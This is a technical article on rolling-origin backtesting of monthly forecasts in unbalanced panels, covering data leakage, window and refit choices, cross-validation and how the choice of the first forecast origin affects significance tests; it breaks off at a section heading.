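# Rolling-origin evaluation of one-month-ahead forecasts in panel data: start points, leakage and unequal histories

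## Panels, forecast origins and the idea of a backtest

Rolling-origin evaluation tests a forecasting model on past data. The tester picks a month, hides all later data, forecasts the next month, and records the error against the true value. The tester then moves forward one month and repeats these steps until the data run out. This kind of test is called a backtest or time series cross-validation, and people who work with data streams call it prequential evaluation.

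The procedure is fairly simple with one long series but harder with a panel, which contains data on several entities (such as firms, countries or products), each observed over several periods. Many panels are unbalanced, meaning that their entities have different start or end dates, because firms fail and shops add products in the middle of the year.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters to make its errors on the available data small. Small errors on those data are therefore partly a result of the fitting, and a model with many parameters can be adjusted more closely to the data.

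Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, a contribution to a journal debate on forecast tests, calculated the size of this effect for linear regression. On the data used for fitting, least squares with $k$ predictors always has a lower sum of squared errors than the true coefficients do. If the noise in the outcomes has variance one, the difference follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, so it averages $k$. When the coefficients are instead estimated on a second, independent sample and applied to the first, the sum is higher than with the true coefficients, again by $k$ on average. Both results hold even if the predictors are unrelated to the outcome, so each useless predictor improves the apparent fit by one unit on average and worsens the predictions by the same amount.

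The effect grows if the researcher tries many models and keeps the best. Hansen and Timmermann simulated outcomes that were pure noise, 50 observations at a time, and set a threshold that a single model, chosen in advance, would exceed 5% of the time on the data used to fit it. When the researcher searched all models of a given size from 25 candidate predictors, the best model exceeded the threshold more than 70% of the time. This was much harder on fresh data. With four predictors per model, the researcher had to search 4,845 models to reach even a 5% chance of success.

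So the natural remedy is to estimate the model on one part of the data (the training data) and measure its errors on another (the test data). In forecasting, the test data must come later than the training data. Economists call this a pseudo-out-of-sample test, and Hansen and Timmermann quote a textbook by Stock and Watson that describes it as "a method for simulating the real-time performance of a forecasting model". It is "pseudo" because the outcomes have already happened, so the tester could have seen them.

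Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objected to economists using these tests to compare models, because splitting the sample wastes data and methods that use the full sample are simpler and more compelling. Hansen and Timmermann partly agree, since holding data back leaves little statistical power for testing whether a coefficient is zero. But a backtest directly addresses a different question, which is how accurate a model's forecasts would have been given what was available at the time. It can also show when a method worked and when it failed, which matters if the relationships in the data shift.

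### Notation

Let $y_{i,t}$ be the value of entity $i$ in month $t$. The forecast origin is the date at which someone makes the forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines it as the last known data point from which forecasting begins. At origin $t$, the forecaster may use only what is known by then. For a one-month-ahead forecast, the target month is $t+1$, the target is $y_{i,t+1}$, and the forecast is $\hat{y}_{i,t+1}$.

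The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, $e_{i,t+1} = y_{i,t+1} - \hat{y}_{i,t+1}$. A loss turns the error into a penalty. Absolute loss is $|e_{i,t+1}|$ and squared loss is $e_{i,t+1}^2$. Suppose a product sold 100 units in month 36, the forecast for month 37 is 104, and sales turn out to be 110. The error is 6, the absolute loss 6 and the squared loss 36. (Squared loss thus treats one miss of 6 as equal to 36 misses of 1, which is sensible if large misses do disproportionate harm and otherwise not.)

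Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, average the squared losses for each entity over the test period,

$$\text{MSFE}_i = \frac{1}{T-T_1}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T-1}\left(y_{i,t+1}-\hat{y}_{i,t+1}\right)^2,$$

where $T$ is the last month of data and $T_1$ is the first origin, the earliest one whose forecasts count. They then average across entities.

An average loss is hard to interpret without a benchmark. The usual one is the naive forecast, which repeats last month's value: $\hat{y}_{i,t+1} = y_{i,t}$. If the data have a yearly pattern, the seasonal naive forecast instead uses the value from the same month last year, $y_{i,t-11}$. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a series is a random walk (each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise), the naive forecast is the best possible forecast, and any model that scores better has been lucky. Stock prices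 are close to a random walk. In the sales example, the naive forecast misses by 10, so the model's absolute loss is 40% lower.

### One origin or many

A fixed-origin test makes all its forecasts from a single date, so one-month-ahead forecasting gives exactly one error per entity. A guide from the R Project, the organisation behind the statistical language R, warns that a poor model may come out ahead only because that month contained an outlier or a sudden shift in level. A panel of two hundred products gives two hundred errors, but this helps less than one might expect because they all come from the same month, and a shock on the scale of Covid-19 can affect every series at once.

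Moving the origin forward supplies errors from different months. The idea goes back at least to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (Armstrong and Grohman, 1972), which Hewamalage and colleagues list among the first descriptions of it. Armstrong and Grohman compared forecasts of US air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which were published judgments, with a simple extrapolation of past growth and an econometric model based on variables such as prices and incomes. Starting from 1962, they forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figure for 1963, forecast 1964 to 1968, and repeated this until they had added the figure for 1967 and forecast only 1968. The six origins gave 21 forecasts per method, with an average error of 5.8% for the econometric model, 19.3% for the extrapolation and 28.1% for the FAA.

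Armstrong and Grohman acknowledge in a footnote that the forecasts were not strictly made in advance, since the events had already happened. They thought this was harmless because they were not experts on air travel. It may have been, but the FAA had published its forecasts at the time, while the competing forecasts came from people who had lived through the 1960s, so the comparison was not quite even. Leakage, the use of information that was not available at the forecast origin, was therefore a concern from the beginning.

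Nearly three decades later Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, complained that researchers had paid attention to which series they tested and how they measured error, but had never formally analysed how to set up the test, which made studies hard to replicate or compare. For individual series he recommended rolling origins, re-estimated coefficients and more than one test period, for efficiency and reliability. Hewamalage and colleagues report two of his reasons. A test needs enough forecasts at each horizon, and a fixed origin supplies only one per series. The error measure also should not depend on a particular phase of business, such as the Christmas season. Rolling-origin evaluation has since become standard, and *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) describes it as the most widely accepted method.

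Using multiple origins also produces more forecasts. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), each model forecasts 30 days ahead for 38 houses from 48 weekly origins, which gives 54,720 forecasts per model. A single origin would have given 1,140.

The design of a backtest can change whether a model appears to beat a naive forecast. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, studied airborne particles at one monitoring station in Elche, Spain. They trained XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 2023. Its errors were 23% to 30% smaller than the naive forecast's at every horizon from one to seven days. When they instead moved the origin through 2020 to 2023, with monthly updates, XGBoost's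 one-day-ahead errors were on average 19% larger than the naive forecast's, and it did no better than naive in 34 of 47 monthly rounds. SARIMA, a classical statistical model with seasonal terms, was more accurate than the naive forecast throughout.

The two tests behind this striking result differ in more than their design. The second covers three extra years, for which the model had less training data. None of the three experiments includes SARIMA on the single split, so the reversal applies only to the ranking of XGBoost against the naive forecast at short range.

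Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, followed this up at 425 European and 365 US stations. When they switched from a single split to a rolling-origin protocol, the best model changed at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the US stations. Both protocols scored forecasts from the same dates, at the start of each month for two years, but the single split fitted each model once while the rolling-origin protocol refitted it every month. The percentages therefore reflect the effect of refitting and don't measure what many origins add.

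Monahan and da Silva also shifted the refitting calendar by fifteen days and measured how much the ranking of models changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). When the scored dates stayed the same, the average change in Europe was 0.230. In an earlier version, where the scored dates shifted too, it was 0.721. Most of that larger change seems to have come from scoring different days. If a ranking based on about two dozen origins per station can change this much, a ranking based on one origin deserves very little trust.

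### A rolling origin is not a rolling window

The two terms sound alike and people mix them up. The origin is the date from which a forecast is made. The window is the stretch of past data used to estimate the model. An origin can roll forward with either of two kinds of window behind it:

- An expanding window keeps all past data and grows at each origin. Economists call this the recursive scheme.
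- A fixed-length window drops its oldest month whenever it gains a new one. This is what most people mean by "rolling window".

The R Project's *Time series cross-validation* manual page describes a widely available backtesting function in which the origin always rolls and the window length is a separate setting, off by default. García Crespi and colleagues used an expanding window for XGBoost. Armstrong and Grohman extrapolated from a fixed-length window, using growth from 1952 to 1962 for forecasts made in 1962 and growth from 1953 to 1963 for those made in 1963.

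An expanding window suits short series because it uses all the data available at each origin. A fixed-length window can be better if the distant past no longer resembles the present. With either window, the tester also chooses whether to re-estimate the model at every origin.

### Six entities over 60 months

Pesaran and colleagues backtested one-month-ahead forecasts on an unbalanced panel of up to 187 components of the US consumer price index, from January 1967 to December 2022. They estimated each model on the latest 60 months and left out any series with a gap in that window. The first forecast was for February 1973, and the 56 years of data allowed up to 599 forecasts per series despite this strict rule.

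For example, a small panel might cover six products over 60 months. Products A and B are present from the start, the other four enter later, and B leaves after month 48.

| Entity | First month | Last month | Months observed | History at origin 36 | History at origin 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 59 |
| B | 1 | 48 | 48 | 36 | left the panel |
| C | 7 | 60 | 54 | 30 | 53 |
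| D | 13 | 60 | 48 | 24 | 47 |
| E | 25 | 60 | 36 | 12 | 35 |
| F | 49 | 60 | 12 | not yet entered | 11 |

The last usable origin is month 59, because a forecast made in month 60 has no outcome to check it against. A 60-month window would therefore leave no forecasts to score, even for A. Requiring 12 observed months would still exclude F, which has only 11 at the last origin. The seasonal naive forecast is also unavailable for F, because F has no value from the same month a year earlier.

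Scoring could start at origin 12, but only A, B and C have any history by then, and C has just six months. Starting at origin 48 gives a fuller panel, with 59 forecasts if F counts from its second month onwards, but B has left by then, so its forecasts are never scored.

A local model is fitted to one entity's series, so for E at origin 36 it has 12 observations. A global model is fitted to all entities together and has 138 observations at the same origin. It must not use month 37 values from E or any other product, because a shock common to all six would make A's sales that month informative about E's.

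A forecast for E at origin 36, made from 12 months of its own data, is hard to compare with a forecast for A at origin 59, made from 59 months. If E's error is larger, the cause may be its short history, but E may also be harder to predict than A, or month 37 may have been hard to predict across the panel.

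## How the monthly loop runs

The loop needs a panel that ends in month $T$, a first origin $T_1$ and a forecasting method. It produces a list of forecasts with their errors. In pseudocode:

```
t = T1
while t < T:
  1. Cut: keep only values known by the end of month t.
  2. Build inputs (lags, averages, calendar terms) from those values.
  3. Tune: choose the model's settings, or keep the earlier choice.
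  4. Fit the model, or keep the earlier fit.
  5. Forecast month t+1 for each eligible entity.
  6. Store the entity, origin, target month and forecast.
  7. Reveal month t+1 and store the outcomes and errors.
  8. Advance: t = t + 1.
```

An entity is eligible at origin $t$ if it has a value for that month and enough earlier values to meet the minimum history, which the tester sets in advance. "Known by" in step 1 is stricter than "dated" because many statistics are published weeks after the month they describe.

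Cutting the data comes before building inputs because an average over the whole panel includes future values, and a later cut doesn't remove them. Storing the forecasts comes before revealing the outcomes so that nobody can adjust a forecast after seeing the result. Every forecast is worth storing, not just a running average of the errors, because some checks need the individual rows. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, for example, the evaluation code confirms that all 24 model configurations cover the same houses, origins and lead times before it computes any score.

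Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the inputs and outcomes come from different months. A one-month-ahead model learns from pairs that match the inputs at the end of one month with the outcome in the next. At origin $t$, the newest complete pair has inputs from month $t-1$ and an outcome from month $t$. The inputs from month $t$ can be used only for forecasting, because their outcome lies in month $t+1$. If a tester builds all the pairs first and then keeps those with inputs dated up to month $t$, the training data at every origin will include the month $t+1$ outcomes that the model is about to forecast.

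### Origins 47 and 48

In the six-product panel, product B's last month is 48 and product F's first is 49, so the origins at months 48 and 49 show what happens when products leave and enter. Suppose a single linear regression predicts next month's sales from this month's for all products, and one observed month is enough to forecast a product.

| Product | Months observed at origin 47 | Forecast for month 48 | Months observed at origin 48 | Forecast for month 49 |
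|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | scored | 48 | scored |
| B | 47 | scored | 48 | made, but no outcome |
| C | 41 | scored | 42 | scored |
| D | 35 | scored | 36 | scored |
| E | 23 | scored | 24 | scored |
| F | not yet entered | none | not yet entered | none |

A product with $n$ observed months supplies $n-1$ training pairs, so the model has 188 pairs at origin 47. Say the regression gives $\hat{y}_{i,t+1} = 8 + 0.9\,y_{i,t}$. Product A sold 120 units in month 47, so its forecast for month 48 is 116. The tester forecasts the other four products in the same way, stores the five forecasts and reveals month 48. A sold 124 units, so the error is 8.

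The origin then moves to month 48. The five new outcomes complete five more pairs, for a total of 193. Refitting on all 193 pairs shifts the equation slightly, say to $9 + 0.9\,y_{i,t}$, and A's forecast for month 49 becomes 120.6. The tester also forecasts B, because nothing in the data at origin 48 shows that it is about to leave. B turns out to have no sales figure for month 49, so its forecast stays in the list without a score. F makes its first sales in month 49, so its first forecast comes at origin 49, for month 50. The two origins have produced ten forecasts and nine errors.

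### January 1980

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, ran the loop on a single series, the monthly change in the US unemployment rate, using 130 economic and financial predictors. Their data begin in February 1960. They made the first forecast in January 1980, for February 1980, from 240 months of data. They then added February to the training data, estimated the model again and forecast March. The window expanded at each origin, and by January 2000 it held 480 months. (They ignored publication delays and later revisions, so nobody in January 1980 could have made quite this forecast.)

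Chi and colleagues used the forecasts for the 1980s and 1990s to choose the model's settings, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They then froze the settings, kept re-estimating the parameters every month, and tested the model on the later years. Because the forecast for February 1980 helped them choose the settings, it is not evidence of the model's accuracy.

The example also shows how much computing the loop can require. Chi and colleagues count about 11,520 combinations of settings and loss functions, each fitted at some 240 origins, for a total of roughly 2.8 million fits. To save time they used warm starts, meaning the optimiser begins each new fit from the estimates at the previous origin. The first fit took 500 passes through the data and each later one took 100, so each combination needed about 24,400 passes instead of the 120,000 required if every fit had started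 from scratch. A warm start leaks nothing as long as the tester runs the origins in order, because the earlier estimates come only from earlier data.

### How much of the past to keep

Monthly series are usually short, since even five years give only 60 observations per entity, so an expanding window is the natural default. Hewamalage and colleagues note that dropping old data makes little difference to exponential smoothing, which weights recent values most heavily and distant ones hardly at all. Dropping old data may help machine-learning models that predict from a fixed number of recent values, because they give a pattern from ten years ago the same weight as one from last year.

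A simple case shows when old data hurt. Suppose the forecast is the average of the last $w$ months, sales vary independently around their mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean shifted by $\delta$ units $m$ months ago. If the window reaches back to the shift or beyond it ($w \geq m$), the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{w} + \delta^2\left(1-\frac{m}{w}\right)^2.$$

The first term is the noise in the target month, which no window can remove. The second is the error in estimating the mean, and it shrinks as the window gets longer. The third is the bias from months before the shift, which grows as the window gets longer.

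If $\sigma = 10$ and the mean shifted 12 months ago, a 12-month window has an expected squared error of 108.3. For a 60-month window, the expected squared error is 117.7 if the shift was 5 units, but only 104.2 if it was 2. The older data are worth keeping unless the shift is larger than about 3.2 units, or a third of the noise's standard deviation. Noise alone accounts for 100 of the error in each case, so a tester may need many forecasts to tell which window is better.

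In practice, nobody knows the size or date of the next shift. One compromise, which Hewamalage and colleagues mention for short series, is to let the window expand at first and then fix its length. Sometimes the only reason to fix the length is speed. The household electricity benchmark fits its ARIMA models (a standard family of statistical models for single series) to only the latest 730 days because the automatic model search is slow.

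### Step size

With a step of one month, every entity gets exactly one forecast for each month it is eligible. Longer steps save computing time but skip test months, and can cover the calendar year unevenly. With a step of 12 months, every forecast is for the same calendar month, and with a step of three months, only four of the twelve calendar months are tested. This is a problem for a shop that makes most of its money in December if December is not one of the months tested.

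The household benchmark has a mild version of this problem. Its weekly origins all fall on a Sunday, so its one-day-ahead results cover only Mondays. The effect is probably small, because electricity use in these homes varies little over the week (Fridays are about 6% above average and the other days are within 3% of it).

If computing time is the obstacle, it is usually better to keep the step at one month and fit the model less often.

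### Refitting or only updating

Refitting a model means estimating its parameters again, while updating it means feeding it new data without changing its parameters. At origin 48 in the example, refitting gave a forecast of 120.6 for product A. Updating alone would put A's latest sales of 124 into the old equation and give 119.6.

Hewamalage and colleagues note that people usually refit exponential smoothing and ARIMA models at every origin, but mostly give machine-learning models new inputs and retrain them occasionally. Even without retraining, some neural networks have to process the whole series again to rebuild their internal state.

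In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested how often such retraining is necessary, using an expanding window on two retail datasets from forecasting competitions, M5 and VN1.

| | M5 | VN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Daily sales at Walmart stores | Weekly sales from 46 mostly online retailers |
| Series | 28,298 | 15,053 |
| Test period | 364 days | 52 weeks |
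| Forecast horizon | 28 days | 13 weeks |
| Step between origins | 1 day | 1 week |
| Most frequent retraining | Every 7 days | Every week |
| Least frequent retraining | Never | Never |

Zanotti tested ten global models, five of them neural networks and five simpler machine-learning methods such as pooled linear regression and boosted trees. Two of the models were too slow to run on M5. For each dataset, Zanotti compared ten retraining intervals. Between retrainings, a model received new data but kept its parameters.

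The retraining interval hardly affected the accuracy of the point forecasts. On M5, accuracy stayed practically the same for most models, and the differences between intervals were not statistically significant. On VN1, retraining less often than every week improved accuracy. Even with no retraining for a year, the loss of accuracy was under 5%. Forecasts of uncertainty were affected somewhat more on M5, where their accuracy fell steadily as the interval grew, but by no more than 5% or 6%.

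Doubling the retraining interval almost halved the computing time, retraining monthly often cut it by 75%, and never retraining cut it by about 90%. On M5, the neural networks' computing time fell less, levelling off at about half the original, which suggests that producing the forecasts took about as long as the training. Zanotti estimated that a year of forecasting with daily data would cost a retailer the size of Walmart about \$750,000 with weekly retraining and \$250,000 with none.

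Zanotti also looked for the best retraining interval for each series and found three to four weeks for M5 and eight to ten weeks for VN1. These figures deserve some caution because he picked the best of ten intervals using the same test results that measured their accuracy. He also acknowledges that demand in both datasets was fairly stable. A model that has gone a year without retraining would probably do much worse after a sudden market change.

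In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti added 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition, in areas such as finance and demographics. The global models again lost less than 5% of their accuracy without retraining. Two local methods, automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA, became steadily less accurate as the retraining interval grew. But Zanotti reports that Spiliotis and Petropoulos found in 2024 that exponential smoothing could go longer between updates without losing accuracy. The studies may have differed in what they did between refits, which matters a lot for exponential smoothing because its forecast depends mainly on an estimate of the current level.

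If infrequent refitting does hurt local models more than global ones, a tester who refits every model once a year to save time will make the global models look better than they are. Unequal schedules cause a similar problem. The household benchmark refits its statistical models every four weeks but trains its neural networks only once, before a test period of almost a year. At the one-week horizon, the best network's errors were about 1% larger than those of exponential smoothing, a difference small enough that it could easily come from the schedule.

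It is unclear how far the retail results carry over to monthly panels. A month of daily sales adds at most about 4% to a series that already has two years of data. In the six-product panel, product E has only 12 months of history at origin 36, so going three months without refitting would leave out new data equal to a quarter of that history. A monthly backtest over ten years also has only 120 origins, and most models can be fitted 120 times in a reasonable time. Refitting every month is therefore the sensible default. For a slow global model on a large, stable panel, refitting every quarter instead probably reduces accuracy only slightly.

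### Whether the procedure changes the winner

Differences of a few percent can still change which model ranks first. Monahan and da Silva counted how often the winner at their air-quality stations changed between a single split and a rolling origin. Because any small change to a test might reorder the models, they also measured a baseline, which was how often the winner changed when they kept the protocol the same and changed only a minor convention within it.

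| What changed | Europe (425 stations) | United States (365 stations) |
|---|---|---|
| Single split to rolling origin | 35.3% | 31.5% |
| Refitting calendar, by 15 days | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| End of the single split's training data, by 1 or 3 months | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The percentages are the share of stations where a different model had the smallest error at four or more of the seven horizons. Switching protocols clearly changes the best model much more often than these small adjustments do.

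Both protocols scored the same dates, so unequal test sets cannot explain the difference between them. Older training data might, because training in the original single split stopped well before the test period, with a median gap of 637 days in Europe. Monahan and da Silva therefore repeated the European comparison with training data that ran up to the start of the test. The average difference between the two protocols, on their 0-to-2 scale of ranking change, fell only from 0.801 to 0.773.

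This control removes the gap before the test, but the single-split model still ages during it. By the last forecast, that model is almost two years old, while the rolling-origin model is at most about a month old. Yet ageing seems a weak explanation for the disagreement between the two procedures, given how little the 637 days mattered. Bad luck in a single fit doesn't explain it well either, since moving the end of the training data hardly changed the winner. Monahan and da Silva therefore provide stronger evidence that the procedures disagree than evidence of why they do.

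Many of the disagreements are between models of similar accuracy. In a test for equal accuracy, the models differed significantly at only 83 of the 425 European stations. Rankings moved less at those 83 (0.624 on average) than at the others (0.844). The winner is therefore less certain where the models are similarly accurate, so a changed winner at a third of the stations doesn't mean that a third of them would get much worse forecasts.

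The two protocols disagreed more often on one-day-ahead forecasts, choosing different models at 47.3% of the European stations. They also disagreed more often when Monahan and da Silva compared nine models instead of three, with the winner changing at 60.2% of the European stations and 67.4% of the US ones. But with nine models the minor adjustments also changed the winner far more often, at 27.2% of European stations for the single split and 22.8% for the rolling origin, so when many similar models compete, which one wins means rather little under any procedure.

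Monahan and da Silva also reran the Elche station and found that the same model won under both protocols. The original reversal appeared when they applied a strict rule about missing data and disappeared under a looser one. Across the European panel, the switch from XGBoost to the naive forecast happened at fewer than 1% of stations.

These results all come from daily measurements of one pollutant, with horizons of one to seven days. Monthly data on firms or products may behave differently. A disagreement between two procedures also doesn't show which is right, since that requires comparing each procedure's estimate with the model's later errors.

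### When ordinary cross-validation is defensible

Researchers made such comparisons during a long debate about ordinary cross-validation, in which the tester shuffles all the observations and divides them into, say, ten parts. The tester trains the model on nine parts, forecasts the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been forecast once. This uses every observation for both training and testing, which is attractive when data are scarce. The obvious objection is that the model trains on observations from later dates than some of those it forecasts.

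That is less damaging than it sounds for one class of models. A purely autoregressive model predicts each value from the last $p$ values of the same series and nothing else:

$$y_{t+1} = g(y_t, y_{t-1}, \ldots, y_{t-p+1}) + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Shuffling the rows may put month 37 in the test set and month 38 in the training set, where the value for month 37 is an input for predicting month 38. This does no harm if the errors $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated, because the error in month 38 then carries no information about the error in month 37. Hewamalage and colleagues report that Bergmeir and co-authors supported this with theory and simulations in 2018.

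Cross-validation gives a reliable estimate of the error only if the model captures all the dependence between months. If the model has too few lags, some of that dependence stays in its errors, the training rows contain information about the test rows, and cross-validation underestimates the true error. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest checking the errors with the Ljung-Box test, which checks for correlation between an error and earlier ones. If the test finds any, the model needs improving however it is evaluated.

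The argument does not cover models with outside predictors. Exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks are also unsuitable because they process a series in order and can't easily handle the gaps that shuffling leaves.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) point out in *Evaluating time series forecasting models* that the earlier experiments, which had favoured cross-validation, mostly used artificial stationary series, whose statistical properties stay constant over time. The experiments also compared about ten estimates from cross-validation with only one from a single split, which was not a fair test.

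Cerqueira and colleagues compared eleven methods of estimating the error a model would make later. They applied each method to the first 70% of each series. They then trained the model on all of that 70%, measured its actual error on the remaining 30%, and checked which estimate was closest.

On artificial stationary series, cross-validation generally beat a single split, as in the earlier work. Methods that move the origin forward through the data gave the best estimates for an autoregressive process with three lags and the worst for a moving-average process, in which each value depends on the previous random shock.

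The results were different on the 62 real series, where repeated holdout was the best method overall. It picks several origins at random, trains on a fixed length of data before each one and tests on the data just after it. This is close to a rolling-origin evaluation with a fixed-length window and irregular steps. Ordinary cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series but was among the worst methods on the 31 non-stationary ones.

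Cross-validation tended to underestimate the later error, while methods that preserve time order tended to overestimate it, probably in part because a model at an early origin has less training data than the final model. Overestimating the error is usually safer for someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast.

These experiments used half-hourly, hourly and daily series, one at a time. Shared shocks make ordinary cross-validation harder to justify in a panel, because shuffling may put product A's sales for month 37 in the training data and product E's sales for the same month in the test data. Applying the Ljung-Box test to each product separately won't detect this problem, because it tests for correlation across months, not across products.

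## Choosing the first origin for a single series

With a single series, such as product A's 60 months of sales, a later first origin avoids forecasts from poorly estimated models but leaves fewer forecasts to evaluate. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, a survey of forecast tests, describe this trade-off and note that researchers had offered little guidance on resolving it.

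Most people choose the first origin by convention. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, found that some economists train on the first 20 years of data, while others hold back the last 10 or 20 years for testing. Stock and Watson's textbook advice is to "pick a date near the end of the sample", which is often a poor choice for comparing models.

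### The trade-off over 60 months

A 60-month series supplies 36 forecasts if scoring starts after month 24, and 12 if it starts after month 48. Suppose two models are compared by their loss differential, the difference between their losses for the same month. If the differential has standard deviation $s$ and is independent from month to month, its average over $P$ forecasts has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{P}$, which is about 1.7 times as large with 12 forecasts as with 36. To lie two standard errors from zero, the average must reach $0.33s$ with 36 forecasts and $0.58s$ with 12.

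An early first origin increases forecast error more for some models than for others. If the mean never shifts, the earlier formula for a forecast that averages $n$ months reduces to $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. A forecast that averages all past months therefore has little estimation error even at month 24. A forecast that averages past values for the same calendar month has much more, because it has only two values to average by then.

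| First origin | Forecasts | Standard error of average loss differential | Mean expected squared error, overall average | Mean expected squared error, calendar-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | $0.14s$ | $1.03\sigma^2$ | $1.52\sigma^2$ |
| 24 | 36 | $0.17s$ | $1.03\sigma^2$ | $1.36\sigma^2$ |
| 36 | 24 | $0.20s$ | $1.02\sigma^2$ | $1.29\sigma^2$ |
| 48 | 12 | $0.29s$ | $1.02\sigma^2$ | $1.25\sigma^2$ |

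These figures assume an expanding window and sales with no yearly pattern. Suppose instead that the true averages of the twelve calendar months vary around the overall average with variance $0.28\sigma^2$. The overall average misses this pattern, so its expected squared error rises to about $1.3\sigma^2$ from either start. The calendar-month average still has an expected squared error of $1.36\sigma^2$ if scoring starts after month 24 and $1.25\sigma^2$ if it starts after month 48. The calendar-month average is therefore expected to score better than the overall average only with the later start.

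Neither result is wrong. The early start measures accuracy with two to five years of history, and the late start measures it with four to five. Someone choosing a model for month 61 has more use for the late result, but has only 12 noisy forecasts to base it on. (Giving the early forecasts less weight is one possible compromise.)

A very short series may have no good first origin. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) avoids the choice by leaving out one year at a time and estimating on all the others. This makes full use of the data, but the model is also estimated on years after the one it predicts, so the method must be justified in the same way as ordinary cross-validation.

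### How the split affects a test

In their simplest example, Hansen and Timmermann ask whether a series has a mean other than zero. The model is $y_t = \beta + \varepsilon_t$, and its forecast is the average of all past values. The benchmark always forecasts zero. A fraction $\rho$ of the $n$ observations serves for the initial estimation, and the test statistic adds up the benchmark's squared errors minus the model's over the rest:

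$$T(\rho) = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t=\lfloor\rho n\rfloor+1}^{n}\left[y_t^2-\left(y_t-\bar y_{t-1}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\bar y_{t-1}$ is the average up to month $t-1$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the noise variance. A positive value means that the model had smaller squared errors than the benchmark.

If $\beta$ is really zero, then in large samples $T(\rho)$ has the same distribution as

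$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2-Z_2^2\right)+\log\rho,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Before this result, users of the test depended on tables from lengthy simulations.

The formula separates two effects of the split. The term $\log\rho$ is negative because estimating a mean that is really zero adds forecast error. In the 60-month example, starting after month 24 gives $\rho = 0.4$ and an expected value of $-0.92$, almost exactly the size of the summed estimation error $1/n$ over origins 24 to 59. Starting after month 48 gives $\rho = 0.8$ and an expected value of $-0.22$. The other term is random noise, and its standard deviation falls from 1.55 to 0.89 with the later start.

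Each split therefore needs its own critical value, the level that $T(\rho)$ must exceed to count as significant. For a model with two useless extra predictors instead of one, the 5% critical value has a simple form:

$$c(\rho) = 2\left[\log\rho-\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\log(0.1)\right].$$

The total is 1.73 for the early start and 1.61 for the late one. These are similar, but the first covers 36 forecasts and the second covers 12. The larger model must therefore reduce the squared error by about $0.05\hat\sigma^2$ per month with the early start and $0.13\hat\sigma^2$ with the late one.

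This is why early splits have more power (a better chance of detecting a real improvement). When $\beta$ is not zero, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is 1.7 times larger for the early start, the same ratio as for the standard errors. Another random term makes the exact effect on power less obvious, but Hansen and Timmermann calculated power for four sizes of $\beta$ and found that it fell as the split moved later.

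Clark and McCracken reach a similar conclusion for a wider set of tests. As a rule of thumb, they suggest at least as many forecasts as initial training observations, and perhaps many more. In a 60-month series, that puts the first origin at month 30 or earlier. They emphasise that the rule is based only on power. If the initial training set is very small, the test may reject too often, especially with a fixed-length window or a model that is never refitted.

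Clark and McCracken warn against estimating the ideal split from the data, because the estimate requires a preliminary backtest on the same series, and the usual critical values may no longer apply afterwards.

### Picking the best split after seeing the results

For any split chosen in advance, the tester can turn $T(\rho)$ into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable if the extra predictors are useless. A valid p-value falls below 5% at most 5% of the time when they are. But suppose the tester computes p-values for many splits and reports the smallest:

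$$p_{\min}=\min_{0.1\le\rho\le0.9}p(\rho).$$

Each split is another chance to get a low p-value by luck, so the smallest p-value across splits, $p_{\min}$, falls below 5% too often. Hansen and Timmermann simulated 10,000 series with no predictability and searched all splits between 10% and 90% of the sample.

| Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate, one extra predictor | Actual rate, five extra predictors |
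|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44.8% | 61.6% |
| 10% | 25.8% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 14.8% | 22.0% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

The 14.8% is about what a tester would get by picking the best of three independent tests. The splits share much of their test data, so their results tend to agree, which keeps the figure from being higher.

When there was no real predictability, the smallest p-value was most likely to come from a late split that left only 10% to 20% of the data for testing. Searching only the splits in that range produced a false positive more than 10% of the time. In a 60-month series, that range contains seven possible first origins, from month 48 to month 54.

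One likely reason is that late splits share less test data. Moving the first origin from month 6 to month 12 removes 6 of 54 forecasts, but moving it from month 48 to month 54 removes 6 of 12. If the predictors help a lot, the smallest p-value tends to come from an early split instead. A model that outperforms only when the test period is short is therefore suspect.

A researcher can benefit from this kind of search without doing it. Hansen and Timmermann point out that if many people test the same series from different start dates, the dates that produced interesting results may influence later researchers' choices.

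### A corrected test and two applications

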